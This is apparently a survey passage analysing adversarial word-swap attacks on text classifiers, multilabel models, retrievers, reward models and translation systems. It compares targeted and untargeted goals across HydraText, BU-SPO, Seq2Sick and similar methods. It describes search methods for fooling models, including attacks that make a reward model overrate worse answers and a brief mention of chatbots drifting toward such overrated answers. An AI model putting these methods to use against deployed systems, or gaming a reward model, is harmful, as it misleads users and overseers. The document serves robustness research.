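Bouri and Saoud claim an improvement of 6.2 points over Text-CRS on IMDB, from 84.4% to 90.6%. The Text-CRS figure is certified accuracy on texts that had already fooled an ordinary model, while theirs is accuracy after one attack, TextFooler, so the difference doesn't show which method is more robust.

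**Bounds on slope and curvature.** S-GBT, the 2026 method by Bouri and colleagues, limits how far the outputs of a network layer can move. Let $\delta_j$ be the change in the layer's input number $j$, and $F_i$ its output number $i$. If $M_{ij}$ is an upper limit on the slope and $T_{ijk}$ an upper limit on the curvature (how quickly the slope changes), then

$$|F_i(x') - F_i(x)| \leq \sum_j M_{ij}|\delta_j| + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{j,k} T_{ijk}|\delta_j||\delta_k|$$

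Training penalises large values of both $M$ and $T$. The 2025 version of the method used only $M$. For a given $M$, adding the curvature term loosens the bound, although Bouri and colleagues present the term as giving tighter guarantees. They define $M$ as a limit on the slope at every possible input, so the sum with $M$ is already a valid bound, and adding a positive term can only increase it. With one input, $M = 0.5$, $T = 0.2$ and $\delta = 1$, the bound rises from 0.5 to 0.6. Any benefit from the curvature term must come from its effect on training.

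The inequality also doesn't certify the label of a text, because it covers only one convolutional layer or one cell of a recurrent network. To prove that a label is safe, a researcher would have to extend the bound through the rest of the network and compare it with the margin between the logits. Bouri and colleagues report only clean accuracy and accuracy under three attacks. The 90.7% on Yahoo! Answers, which they call "certified robust accuracy", is the accuracy under the particle swarm attack, so a better search might lower it.

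Bouri and colleagues' method lowered clean accuracy on Yahoo! Answers from 72.6% with standard training to 63.3% for the convolutional network, and from 74.7% to 66.4% for the recurrent one. The curvature penalty does little for convolutional networks with ReLU, a common activation function made of two straight pieces, because their curvature is zero almost everywhere, so Bouri and colleagues used a smooth function instead. Their analysis assumes that the text keeps its length, so it covers word swaps but not deletions.

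## Experiments that ran both goals with the same method

Few researchers have used the same method for both targeted and untargeted attacks on the same kind of text. The fullest results come from the 2021 papers that introduced HydraText and BU-SPO. Every method in the HydraText paper succeeded less often in targeted attacks than in untargeted ones. In the BU-SPO paper, however, half of the targeted success rates were higher than the untargeted rate.

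Since every targeted success is also an untargeted one, a targeted rate should normally be the lower of the two, but this doesn't tell us by how much. A simple baseline helps. Suppose an attacker runs an untargeted search and then draws a target at random from the $K-1$ wrong labels. As with the random starts of label-only attacks, the success rate is divided among the wrong labels, so an untargeted rate of $u$ gives a targeted rate of

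$$\frac{u}{K-1}$$

with no steering at all. If a targeted search does no better than this against random targets, it has gained nothing from knowing the target.

### Sentence pairs with three labels

Liu and colleagues attacked 44,237 correctly classified texts and sentence pairs across five datasets and several models. They report using every correctly classified test item of 10 to 100 words, but they list exactly 5,000 AG's News texts for each of three models, which suggests they capped the number. An attack failed if it changed more than 25% of the words, and it could run the model at most 6,000 times per text.

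In untargeted attacks on BERT with AG's News, HydraText succeeded on 75.0% of texts, particle swarm on 66.4%, TextFooler on 57.5%, PWWS on 47.0% and the genetic algorithm on 34.8%. The targeted attacks used only SNLI, where HydraText's success rate was 73.9%, 18.3 percentage points below its untargeted rate of 92.2%. Its 75.0% on AG's News is not comparable with the targeted rate because the datasets differ.

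The targeted attack had to turn entailments into contradictions and vice versa. For a neutral pair, the researchers picked one of those two labels at random as the target, so neutral was never a target. The table shows the results for BERT on 2,433 pairs, with half the untargeted rate as the baseline.

| Method | What the attacker sees | Untargeted | Targeted | Half the untargeted rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
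| PWWS | Probabilities | 54.6% | 30.3% | 27.3% |
| Genetic algorithm | Probabilities | 59.8% | 37.4% | 29.9% |
| TextFooler | Probabilities | 88.9% | 56.0% | 44.5% |
| Particle swarm | Probabilities | 91.9% | 72.8% | 46.0% |
| HydraText | Probabilities | 92.2% | 73.9% | 46.1% |
| GADe | Top label | 89.0% | 70.8% | 44.5% |
| HydraText | Top label | 94.9% | 82.6% | 47.5% |

PWWS barely beats the baseline, while HydraText and particle swarm beat it by more than 25 points. The baseline is only approximate because the targets weren't fully random. If attacks on entailment examples usually end at neutral, as seems likely, an unsteered search would reach contradiction less than half the time, and PWWS would be steering better than its margin over the baseline indicates.

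TextFooler and particle swarm are only three points apart without a target but almost 17 points apart with one. A weak search can do well when either wrong label will do, but it struggles when it has to produce a specific one. The gap isn't due to search alone, though, because TextFooler takes its substitutes from word embeddings and particle swarm takes them from HowNet, a database that lists the units of meaning in each word.

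GADe and the label-only version of HydraText can be compared more directly, since both swap in synonyms and use only the top label. HydraText's targeted success rate is 11.8 points higher, so GADe must have missed a reachable target on at least that share of the pairs. Without a target, HydraText's lead is 6.0 points. The gap between the goals is therefore 18.2 points with GADe's search and 12.4 with HydraText's, so about a third of GADe's gap came from its search. The remaining 12.4 points could come from targets that no permitted swaps can reach, from further search failures, or from both.

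Surprisingly, HydraText did better using only the model's top label than using its probabilities. However, the label-only version queried the model far more often. The two versions also used different substitutes, with those for the probability version coming from HowNet, so the table can't isolate the effect of using probabilities.

The successful targeted attacks changed only slightly more of each text than the untargeted ones. For HydraText with probabilities, the modification rate rose from 10.3% to 11.8%, and the similarity score fell from 0.607 to 0.554. As usual, these averages probably leave out the hardest pairs.

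The pattern holds on the two older networks that Liu and colleagues tested, where HydraText's targeted success rates were 20.5 and 22.5 points below its untargeted rates. They explain the lower targeted rates only by the fact that every targeted success is also an untargeted success. This accounts for the direction of the gap, but its size varies between methods, which shows that it also depends on how each method searches and which words it may use.

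### News texts with four labels

Yang and colleagues attacked 1,000 AG's News texts per model and tried all four labels as targets. The table gives the success rates for the version of BU-SPO that uses a semantic filter, and the average number of words changed is in brackets. The last column is the mean of the four targeted rates.

| Model under test | Untargeted | World | Sports | Business | Sci/Tech | Mean |
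|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-based convolutional network | 93.4% (4.17) | 95.6% (3.58) | 91.1% (5.47) | 93.8% (4.38) | 93.4% (4.41) | 93.5% |
| Word-based recurrent network | 89.1% (5.65) | 90.8% (5.21) | 91.3% (5.37) | 91.0% (4.64) | 88.8% (5.11) | 90.5% |
| Character-based convolutional network | 91.5% (3.62) | 66.0% (9.11) | 66.2% (8.79) | 81.0% (5.49) | 96.1% (2.81) | 77.3% |

On the character-based network, the choice of target class matters more than whether the attack is targeted or untargeted. Attacks aimed at Sci/Tech succeeded on 96.1% of texts with fewer than three changed words, while those aimed at World took more than nine and still failed on a third of the texts. This may be because rare synonyms contain letter patterns that the network associates with technology. On the recurrent network, results for the four targets differ by less than three points.

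Six of the twelve targeted rates are higher than the untargeted rate for the same model. This would be impossible if the searches were perfect and the texts and permitted swaps were the same for both goals, but in practice it could happen in several ways.

The two rates may cover different texts. An attack aimed at Sci/Tech makes sense only for texts that aren't already Sci/Tech, while the untargeted attack covers all four classes. If the untargeted attack succeeds on 97% of World, Sports and Business texts but only 75% of Sci/Tech texts, its overall rate is 91.5%, while an attack aimed at Sci/Tech could reach 97%. This could explain the 96.1% in the table. But if the classes are equally common, every text counts equally in the mean over all four targets, so the difference in texts can't lift that mean above the untargeted rate. The mean is slightly higher on both word-based networks, so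 the difference in texts can't be the full explanation.

The recurrent network's higher success rate for targeted attacks could result from how successes were counted. Yang and colleagues define the target as different from the correct label, but also describe attacking 1,000 texts "to the four target labels". If they included texts that already had the target label and counted them as successes, about a quarter of each sample succeeded automatically. Removing those texts would lower the mean from 90.5% to 87.3% for the recurrent network, below the untargeted rate, and from 77.3% to 69.7% for the character-based network.

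The permitted swaps also change with the goal, because BU-SPO picks its extra names differently for each one. A targeted attack can therefore succeed with a swap that was unavailable to the untargeted version. This makes BU-SPO's comparison less controlled than HydraText's, though it may better reflect what an attacker would do.

Finally, the greedy untargeted search may have missed texts that a search for one fixed label could change. The published averages can't separate these explanations. Results for each text would mostly separate them, because if the targeted attack succeeded on a text where the untargeted attack failed, the cause must be the search or the extra names.

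PWWS's success rate again fell more than that of the stronger method, BU-SPO, when the attacks were targeted. On the character-based network, PWWS fell from 75.5% to an average of 49.5%, while BU-SPO fell from 91.5% to 77.3%.

### What more labels do

Adding labels gives an untargeted attack more ways to succeed, but it also adds targets that may be hard to reach and widens the range of possible results. With ten labels and an untargeted success rate of 87.2%, the unsteered baseline, which spreads those successes evenly over the nine wrong labels, is only 9.7%.

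That 87.2% is BU-SPO's result for the word-based convolutional network on Yahoo! Answers. Yang and colleagues ran no targeted attacks on this dataset, so the effect of ten labels on the gap remains untested. Their untargeted results can still be compared with those for AG's News:

| Model under test | Dataset | Success | Words changed | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-based convolutional network | AG's News | 93.4% | 4.17 | 0.912 |
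| Word-based convolutional network | Yahoo! Answers | 87.2% | 1.96 | 0.829 |
| Character-based convolutional network | AG's News | 91.5% | 3.62 | 0.953 |
| Character-based convolutional network | Yahoo! Answers | 98.3% | 1.03 | 0.934 |

Success rose on one network and fell on the other, so having more labels didn't reliably make the untargeted goal easier. The successful attacks did need far fewer words. In one question about prostate cancer, replacing only the name of the disease with "prostatic adenocarcinoma" changed the predicted label. The number of labels may not explain this difference, because the models were also much less accurate on Yahoo! Answers before any attack (71.2% and 64.6%, compared with 90.8% and 89.2% on AG's News), which suggests that many of their correct predictions had narrow margins.

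*To Transfer or Not to Transfer* (2020) examines how the number of classes affects targeted attacks. It reports an average success rate of 75%, but no untargeted rate for comparison. The paper also compares its attack with earlier ones on IMDB film reviews. Its targeted attack succeeded 96.7% of the time, and the non-targeted ones between 67.45% and 93.92%. Since IMDB has only two labels, the two goals are the same there, and the differences must come from the methods, the models and the attackers' access.

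### Labels that have an order

Star ratings raise a different problem because some wrong labels are close to the correct one. In *SemAttack*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2022) used Yelp reviews with five ratings and chose the most opposite rating as the target, which was five stars for one- and two-star reviews and one star for all others.

Their method keeps the same substitutes and the same search for both goals. It adds a small shift to the word embeddings, adjusts the shift by gradient descent, and replaces each word with the permitted substitute closest to the shifted embedding. Only one term of the loss depends on the goal. For an untargeted attack, it is the gap between the correct label's logit and that of its strongest rival, as in the untargeted image attack that MultiTargeted outperformed. For a targeted attack, the search tries to lower

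$$\max_{k \neq t} z_k - z_t$$

until the target leads by a chosen margin. This compares the target with its strongest rival, whichever label that is, so it avoids the weakness of MultiTargeted.

Wang and colleagues also adapted three other attacks to both goals: HotFlip, TextFooler, and BERT-Attack, which uses a language model to propose substitutes. They report that their own method had the highest success rates for both goals.

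An untargeted success on this task may mean very little, because changing the predicted rating from four stars to five is enough, and people could reasonably disagree about which of those is correct. BERT was only 70.6% accurate on the unchanged reviews. A change from one star to five is much harder to defend. In one of the paper's examples, a complaint that a business needs "experienced" sales staff went from one star to five when "skilled" replaced that word. This took only one swap, so the distance between two ratings is a poor guide to how many swaps a targeted attack needs.

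Papers that use the same data also differ in how they choose targets. On SNLI, Wang and colleagues always chose entailment as the target for neutral pairs, while Liu and colleagues split these pairs between entailment and contradiction. The two papers' targeted rates for TextFooler would therefore not be directly comparable even if everything else matched.

### Swaps that correct an error

Lepekhin and Sharoff (2021) use "targeted" in an unusual sense in *Experiments with adversarial attacks on text genres*. Their classifier, built on the multilingual model XLM-RoBERTa, assigns one of ten genres, such as News, Legal or Review. In the untargeted attack, they start from texts that the model classifies correctly and try to make it assign any wrong genre. In the targeted attack, they start from texts that it misclassifies and try to make it assign the correct genre.

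They divided the training texts into five parts, trained a model on four and attacked the fifth, repeating this for each part. Both attacks used a modified TextFooler with 15, 30 or 50 possible substitutes per word. The targeted attack used the substitute that most raised the probability of the correct genre.

| Language | Goal | Texts changed | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Correct genre → any wrong one | 416 to 453 | 32.9% to 35.8% |
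| English | Wrong genre → correct one | 233 to 254 | 34.2% to 37.2% |
| Russian | Correct genre → any wrong one | 686 to 744 | 47.4% to 51.4% |
| Russian | Wrong genre → correct one | 317 to 328 | 57.3% to 59.3% |

The corrections have higher success rates than the untargeted attacks, yet Lepekhin and Sharoff conclude that targeted attacks are considerably harder. The denominators probably explain the contradiction. The Russian untargeted percentages imply a total of 1,447 texts, the size of the whole Russian training set, although the attack could start only from correctly classified texts. The targeted percentages imply 553 texts. If those are the model's errors, it classified the other 894 correctly, and the 744 successful untargeted attacks are 83% of those, well above the 59% for corrections. The same calculation for English gives 78% and 37%, but is less certain because the implied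 total of 1,264 doesn't match the 1,184 training texts the paper lists.

Even with matching denominators, these rates couldn't show how much harder an attack is when it has a target, because no text appears in both groups. A misclassified text may lie close to the border with its correct genre, which would make it easier to correct than to push toward an arbitrary target. The subset relation doesn't apply to corrections either.

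The corrections are more useful as evidence about the errors. If one or two harmless swaps correct a prediction, the error depended on the wording rather than on a consistent misclassification of the genre. Some correct predictions were equally fragile. For example, replacing "this charity" with "that charity" in an appeal for members changed its label from Promotion to Argument.

Lepekhin and Sharoff also added the changed texts to the training data with their correct labels. Texts from the untargeted attack raised accuracy on a separate English test set from 74.7% to as much as 79.6%, but made almost no difference in Russian. Texts from the targeted attack produced worse classifiers. This is plausible because the old model already classifies the changed texts correctly, so training a new model on them should help less. There were also fewer of these texts.

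### Large language models as classifiers

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared the two goals on a large language model used as a classifier, whether fine-tuned or prompted. The existing comparisons use BERT and older, smaller networks, so gaps like the 12 to 33 points in the SNLI table may not carry over to current models.

Recent work mostly tests the untargeted goal. Liang and colleagues ran untargeted tests of PivotAttack on models including Qwen and Gemma, two families of large language models. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) describes its attack as untargeted, although the attack uses the model's probabilities and could in principle target a chosen label by using that label's probability. Singh and colleagues tested GAversary only on two-label sentiment tasks.

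*Confidence Elicitation* (2025) comes closer to what a paired test would need. It tracks a large language model's confidence in its answers as the attack swaps words, so the attacker can see a wrong label become more probable before the prediction changes. In one example, the wrong label's probability rose over several swaps while the model still answered "positive". An attacker could use the same information to track the probability of one chosen label.

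A language model can also refuse to answer or give an answer that isn't on the list of labels. A refusal differs from the reference label, so it counts as a success under the plain definition of an untargeted attack, but it never counts as a targeted success. If swaps caused refusals on 5% of texts, the untargeted success rate could rise by five points without any text receiving a wrong label, and the gap between the goals would widen by the same amount. Liang and colleagues left out the texts that Qwen and Gemma refused to classify. A paired test should exclude such texts for both goals and report how many it excluded.

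## Outputs that are not a single label: label sets, scores and generated text

The experiments so far attacked models that return one label. Other types of output give an attacker more possible goals. If a model assigns several labels, an attack can remove one, add one, or do both. An attack on a score can only raise or lower it, while an attack on a translation can change one word or all of them.

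### Label sets: removing a label and adding one

Suppose the classifier in the running example assigns every label with a logit above 1.2. The headline then gets two labels, World (2.0) and Business (1.3). Swap A lowers World to 1.0, which achieves the goal of removing a label but not the goal of adding one. Swap B raises Sports to 1.5, which adds that label but removes none.

Other models return a fixed number of the highest-scoring labels. If the classifier always returns two, swap B puts Sports ahead of Business, and the set becomes World and Sports. Swap A doesn't change the set because it only reverses the order of World and Business. Since the number of labels is fixed, removing one always adds another, and the hard part for an attacker is choosing which one is added.

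Qaraei and Babbar (2021), in *Adversarial Examples for Extreme Multilabel Text Classification*, attacked models that tag each text with a few labels out of thousands. The product dataset AmazonCat-13K has 13,330 labels, and Wikipedia-31K has 30,938. They define a non-targeted attack as one that pushes any correct label out of the top *k*. Their targeted attacks either push out a correct label chosen in advance or bring in a chosen incorrect one. If each text had a single label, the first of these would be an untargeted attack, since there would be only one label to remove.

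The search is nearly the same whether the attacker wants to remove a label or add one. The attacker masks each word in turn to see how far the chosen label's score moves, then tries replacements that BERT proposes for the most important words. The attacker keeps the replacement that lowers the score most when removing a label, or raises it most when adding one. The table shows the success rates.

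| Model under test | Dataset | Removal | Addition | Addition, related labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APLC-XLNet | Wikipedia-31K | 89.94% | 1.67% | 16.29% |
| APLC-XLNet | AmazonCat-13K | 85.12% | 49.09% | 53.70% |
| AttentionXML | Wikipedia-31K | 96.66% | 36.53% | 38.00% |
| AttentionXML | AmazonCat-13K | 84.40% | 1.95% | 12.06% |

The removals changed at most 2.2% of the words on average. Qaraei and Babbar explain the gap by noting that an attacker can remove a label by weakening words already in the text, but has to find the right words in a huge vocabulary to add one. They conclude that the models are robust to additions, which seems too strong given that about half of the attempts succeeded for one model and dataset. For the last column, they attacked only texts that already had a label related to the target, such as "canoeing" when the target was "sailing". This raised every rate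 by 1.5 to 14.6 percentage points.

The removals also required smaller changes in rank. In all seven examples that the paper prints, one swap moved the label from fourth or fifth place to sixth or seventh. In an article on Gregg shorthand, replacing "executives" with "companies" moved the label "shorthand" from fifth to seventh. A label to be added may start thousands of places down. The two goals also used different texts, because an attacker can only remove a label from a text that has it. Some of the swaps look invalid. In one product description, "sharp" became "acute", although Sharp was apparently the manufacturer.

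Rare labels were the easiest to remove. When Qaraei and Babbar required a similarity above 0.8, the attack success rate was still more than 30 points higher for the rarest labels than for the most common ones. Training with a loss that gives rare labels more weight made the rarest ones 10 to 40 points more robust, but it made common labels less robust on Wikipedia-31K.

An ordinary success rate doesn't fit label sets well, since an attack may remove two labels out of three. In their 2025 paper on dynamic outputs, Wang and colleagues introduce LI-ASR, the share of the original labels that the attack removed. If $Y$ is the original set and $Y'$ the new one, the value for one text is

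$$1 - \frac{|Y \cap Y'|}{|Y|}$$

and LI-ASR is the average over all texts. Suppose a model labels a message Joy, Surprise and Love, and after the attack labels it Joy and Anger. One of the three original labels remains, so the value is 2/3. If the attack had added Anger and removed nothing, the value would be 0. LI-ASR therefore measures only removal. With the threshold of 1.2 in the running example, swap A scores 0.5 and swap B scores 0, even though B is exactly what an attacker who wants to add Sports is looking for.

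Wang and colleagues' one-query attack removed between 29% and 53% of the original labels on three emotion classifiers, while five other label-only attacks removed between 10% and 28%. Aiming at a distant label helps here because a change that barely stops a text from reading as negative can leave a label such as Surprise in place.

### Scores: up or down

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) studies three kinds of model that return a score. A retriever scores how well a passage matches a search query, a reranker reorders the passages a retriever found, and a reward model scores a chatbot's answers, often to guide the chatbot's training. These models have no output label for the attacker to change or target, so the attacker chooses whether to raise or lower the score.

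Checking only whether a score moves in the intended direction is a weak test, because almost any swap will move a score slightly. Tamber and colleagues therefore compare texts. An attack on a retriever or reranker succeeds if an altered irrelevant passage ranks first. An attack on a reward model succeeds if an altered version of a worse answer outscores the better one. Two texts have only one wrong order, so the targeted and untargeted goals are the same, as they are with two labels. With a hundred passages the goals differ, because an untargeted attack only has to move the right passage out of first place, while a targeted attack has to put a particular passage there.

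All the swap attacks in the study push scores up. The search tests 256 candidates per step for up to 512 steps. The table gives the success rates for models without special training, with the average number of steps in brackets. (A failed search counts as 512 steps.)

| Model under test | Swaps chosen with the gradient | Swaps proposed by a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Retriever | 100% (16) | 100% (34) |
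| Reranker | 97.9% (62) | 93.8% (88) |
| Reward model | 95.3% (94) | 99.3% (49) |

Tamber and colleagues chose the large budget to compare models by the number of steps. Training the reward model on several kinds of attack at once cut the success rate of gradient-guided swaps to 64.7%, but swaps proposed by a language model still succeeded 97.0% of the time.

The success test relies on the original judgements of relevance and quality, which may no longer hold after dozens of swaps. If a swap corrects a wrong city name in the worse answer, the reward model *should* score that answer higher. Some of the 99.3% counted as successes may be such corrections, especially because a language model proposes words that fit the context.

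The threats that Tamber and colleagues consider all involve raising a score. Spammers want their pages to rank first, and a chatbot in training can drift towards answers that the reward model overrates. Pushing a competitor's page down the rankings would require lowering its score instead. The multilabel results suggest that this would be easier, since spoiling a match only requires changing words that are already in the text, but their study includes no score-lowering attack that could confirm it.

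### Generated text: how much of the output has to change

Tamber and colleagues note that success is hard to define for open-ended generation unless the attacker chooses a specific output. Some attacks on chat models do this by searching for tokens that produce a chosen output. Success is easier to judge in translation because the source text largely determines what counts as a correct output.

A translation model chooses each output word from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. If any difference from the original translation counts as a success, the untargeted goal is almost trivial. Cheng, Yi and colleagues (2018), in *Seq2Sick*, report that an earlier attack reached 98.8% on translation by changing one word. They left this goal out of their own experiments, partly because the only difference might be a word such as "the" or "a". Researchers have used several stricter goals instead:

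| Goal | What the new output must do |
|---|---|
| Lower quality | Match a reference translation less well |
| Non-overlap | Differ from the original output at every position |
| Mute | Leave out a chosen word |
| Insert | Contain one or more chosen words |
| Flip | Contain a chosen new word in place of a chosen old one |

The first two are untargeted, and the last two are targeted. Muting is partly targeted, because the attacker chooses which word disappears but not what replaces it.

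Seq2Sick covers non-overlap and insertion. Let $z_t^{(w)}$ be the logit of word $w$ at output position $t$, and $s_t$ the original word there. For non-overlap, the search tries to lower

$$\sum_t \max\left\{-\epsilon,\; z_t^{(s_t)} - \max_{w \neq s_t} z_t^{(w)}\right\}$$

Each term is the gap between the scores of the original word and its highest-scoring alternative, as in an untargeted attack on a classifier. Because of the floor of $-\epsilon$, the search gains nothing by widening this gap further at a position where the word has already changed. Cheng and colleagues describe the goal as an output that shares no words with the original, but the formula only compares words at the same position. A translation that adds one word at the front and shifts the rest along by one could pass with nearly all its words intact.

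To insert a keyword $k$, the search tries to lower

$$\min_t \max\left\{-\epsilon,\; \max_{w \neq k} z_t^{(w)} - z_t^{(k)}\right\}$$

The minimum selects the position where the keyword is closest to being the highest-scoring word, so the attacker doesn't have to specify where it should appear. With several keywords, the search sums one such term per keyword and skips any position already filled by a keyword, because two keywords could otherwise be assigned to the same position. A single keyword can do harm. For example, if "verhaftet" (arrests) replaces "hilft" (helps) in the German translation of "policeman helps protesters to keep the assembly in order", the sentence becomes a report of an arrest.

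The search adjusts the embeddings of all the source words together, with a penalty that leaves most of them unchanged, and maps the embeddings back to real words after every step. When Cheng and colleagues adjusted the embeddings freely and looked up the nearest words only at the end, all 100 attempts to insert a keyword failed. They report high success rates with the full method after changing fewer than three words.

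### Muting a word and flipping it

*On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation* (Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou, 2018) extends HotFlip to translation into English from French, German and Czech. Its attacks change characters rather than whole words, so its results are more relevant to attack goals than to word swaps. The attacker can mute a word in the translation by raising that word's loss and ignoring the rest of the output, or replace it by lowering the loss of the new word.

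A good attack of either kind leaves the rest of the translation alone. Their success test uses BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences two texts share:

$$\frac{\text{BLEU}(T, T_{\text{adv}})}{\text{BLEU}(T, T_p)} \geq \alpha$$

$T$ is the original translation, $T_{\text{adv}}$ is the new one, and $T_p$ is the original with only the chosen word muted or replaced. A higher $\alpha$ requires more of the rest of the translation to be preserved. An unchanged translation would also satisfy the formula, so a separate check is needed to confirm that the chosen word is gone.

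The untargeted attack changed every word and aimed only to lower the BLEU score against a reference translation. Random edits did this almost as well as edits chosen with the gradient. The French system scored 4.85 after random insertions and 4.74 after chosen ones, and random swaps of neighbouring letters in German did more damage than chosen swaps. The gradient helped much more with muting, where the attack tries to remove a particular word from the translation. For French, successful muting attacks needed an average of 1.9 character changes with the gradient and 7.7 without it. Ebrahimi and colleagues conclude that an untargeted test on such a brittle system is a poor way to compare attacks.

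Replacing a word was much harder than muting it, even when the new word was the one the model already ranked second. When the target was the word ranked 100th, attacks succeeded less than a tenth as often as with the second-ranked word. In one successful attack, a misspelling of "Psychotherapeut" changed "therapist" to "psychopath" in the output.

Wallace, Stern and Song (2020), in *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, flipped output words by swapping tokens (words or pieces of words) in the English source. Because commercial translators give no gradients, they attacked a substitute model trained to imitate each one. The goal was to turn one word of the German output into its antonym. The search lowered the antonym's loss at the position of the original word. The results are for 200 sentences and the systems of April 2020:

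| System | Flips on the imitation | Tokens changed | Successful flips that transferred | Flips on the real system, as a share of all sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 87.5% | 10.1% | 22.0% | 19% |
| Bing | 79.5% | 10.7% | 12.0% | 10% |
| Systran | 77.0% | 13.3% | 23.0% | 18% |

The last column is the product of the first and third rates. In an example with a different target, changing "100°F" to "102°F" in a call for help made Google's system write "22°C", a comfortable room temperature.

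Wallace and colleagues developed an untargeted attack on the translation system Systran that needed no separate search for each sentence. They added the same word seven times to the end of each input, and the resulting translations had a BLEU score of only 5.46 against Systran's translations of the original inputs. Adding seven random tokens instead gave a score of about 60.

### When the new translation is correct

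The easiest way to get "sleeping" into a translation is to put "sleeping" into the source, but the translation is then correct. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Targeted Adversarial Attacks for Neural Machine Translation*, object that earlier tests counted such cases as successful attacks. Muting, which aims to keep a word out of the translation, has the same problem, because an attacker can delete "working" from the source and the translation will rightly leave it out.

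Wu and colleagues used a bilingual dictionary to measure how often this happens on 1,418 English–Chinese sentence pairs. They counted a successful insertion as invalid if the source sentence had gained a translation of the inserted word, and a successful muting as invalid if the source sentence had lost the translation of the muted word.

| Attack | Goal | Success | Invalid share of successes | Valid successes |
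|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seq2Sick | Insert | 59.17% | 44.22% | 33.0% |
| TextFooler, using gradients | Mute | 84.64% | 60.84% | 33.1% |
| Random replacement | Mute | 53.89% | 64.05% | 19.4% |
| Targeted flips | Mute | 45.59% | 67.71% | 14.7% |

The last column multiplies the success rate by the valid share. Randomly replacing 30% of the tokens muted the chosen word in more than half of the texts but never inserted a chosen word. Inserting one takes a search, because random changes are unlikely to produce one particular word out of a whole vocabulary.

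The figure for targeted flips doesn't apply to the antonym experiment. Wu and colleagues counted a success whenever the original word disappeared, while Wallace and colleagues required the antonym to appear and barred the attack from putting the antonym's translation, or a synonym of it, into the source. The dictionary can also err in both directions. For example, if an attack replaces "working" with a synonym that the dictionary doesn't list, the old translation may still be right. If that translation then disappears, the error is real, but the test would mark it as invalid.

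The remedy is to have the attacker pick a source word, such as "working", and change only the other words in the sentence. The attack succeeds if none of the dictionary's translations of "working" appears in the output. All of them must be absent because the new context may call for a different translation. The changed sentence must also be fluent and meaningful, since a translator can't be expected to handle a word correctly in a nonsensical sentence.

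Wu and colleagues also designed an attack for this rule, called TWGA. It assigns a probability to each possible token at every replaceable position, then adjusts these probabilities by gradient descent so that the protected word's translations score below some other token at every step of the output. Two language models, one reading forwards and one backwards, are used to penalise unnatural text. The attacker then samples up to 100 versions of the sentence, stopping at the first success. On a Transformer, the standard type of network for translation, TWGA had a success rate of 72.91%, compared with 47.19% for a version of Seq2Sick with its goal reversed and 34.47% for targeted flips.

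These rates overstate how many texts meet all the conditions. People rated the altered versions of 100 sentences on which every attack except random replacement had succeeded, and they called only 34% of TWGA's versions meaningful, 60% mediocre and 6% meaningless. The rule covers only muting. The matching rule for insertion is to keep translations of the new word out of the source, as the antonym experiment did.

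### Comparing the loss in the input with the loss in the output

Protecting one word doesn't help when the attack aims to damage the whole translation. *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (Michel, Li and colleagues, 2019) proposes comparing how much meaning the input lost with how much the output lost. This extends the idea of validity to translation, where a large change in the output's meaning is evidence of an error only if the input's meaning changed little.

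Let $s$ be the similarity between the original and changed source, from 0 to 1. Let $q$ be the original translation's similarity to a reference translation, and $q'$ that of the new one. The relative loss in the output is

$$d = \frac{q - q'}{q}$$

or zero if the translation improved. The attack counts as successful if

$$s + d > 1$$

which is the same as $d > 1 - s$. Suppose the translation's score falls from 0.60 to 0.30, so that $d$ is 0.5. If the source kept a similarity of 0.8, the total is 1.3 and the attack succeeds. If the source kept only 0.4, the total is 0.9, because the attack did more damage to the input than to the output.

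Michel and colleagues tested three kinds of substitution on twelve combinations of translation model and language pair. They measured both similarities with chrF, which counts shared sequences of characters. For swapping letters inside words, their published averages add up to between 1.03 and 1.10, above 1 in all twelve cases. For replacing words with any word in the vocabulary, the total exceeded 1 in only one case. For replacing words with one of their ten nearest neighbours among the embeddings, the totals were between 0.91 and 0.98.

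By this measure, swaps for similar words harmed the source more than the translation. But chrF scores tend to be higher for misspellings than for synonyms. "Film" and "movie" share no character sequence longer than one letter, so a perfect synonym can lower the score as much as an unrelated word, while a word with two letters reversed keeps most of its score. Michel and colleagues found that chrF matched human judgements better than the other two automatic measures they tried, but they still treat human judgement as the standard.

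Michel and colleagues also explain how to adapt the measure to a targeted attack. The output score would reflect whether the keyword appears, and the input score whether its translation is absent from the source. If an attack added "sleeping" to both, the lower input score would then cancel the gain in the output score. For a classifier, $d$ is 1 whenever the label changes, so any similarity above zero would push the total past 1. Michel and colleagues note that the threshold has to change with the task.

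## What each kind of swap can explain about a model

Researchers also use word swaps to explain predictions. In *AllenNLP Interpret*, Wallace, Tuyls and colleagues (2019) describe a toolkit for this. They use an untargeted attack to answer a "sensitivity question" about how the prediction would change if someone replaced certain words, and a targeted attack to answer an "almost counterfactual question" about which words to swap to get a specific prediction. They don't explain why the second question is only "almost" counterfactual, but how much a targeted swap can explain depends on that.

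### The toolkit and its examples

The toolkit is part of the AllenNLP library and covers six types of task, including text classification and reading comprehension. Besides HotFlip, it offers saliency maps and input reduction. It uses the model's own prediction as the reference label.

In the paper's example, a sentiment classifier gives a positive label to a review that ends "I would recommend it to anyone!" When "inadequate" replaces "anyone", the label becomes negative. One negative word in an odd place outweighed "interesting" and "recommend" elsewhere in the review. We learn much less about "anyone", which expresses little sentiment. Because the classifier has only two labels, the example fits targeted and untargeted swaps equally well.

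As worded, the sensitivity question is about words somebody has already picked. HotFlip instead searches for words that will change the prediction, so its results are closer to a worst case than to the model's usual sensitivity.

Targeted and untargeted swaps differ most in what they can explain about a masked language model, which fills in a blank from a vocabulary of thousands of words. In one of the toolkit's demonstrations, BERT predicts the missing word for the person who "rushed to the emergency room to see her patient". It assigns a probability of 47.1% to "nurse", 16.4% to "woman" and 10.0% to "doctor". An untargeted attack would succeed if "woman" became the top prediction, which would reveal little. A user who wants to know how BERT associates jobs with gender can choose "doctor" as the target, or look for swaps that make the model fill another blank with "she".

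Even a targeted result needs interpreting. If replacing "his" with "her" later in the sentence makes the model predict "she", the model is only following the grammar. If replacing "surgeon" with "nurse" makes it predict "she", it has probably learned to associate nursing with women.

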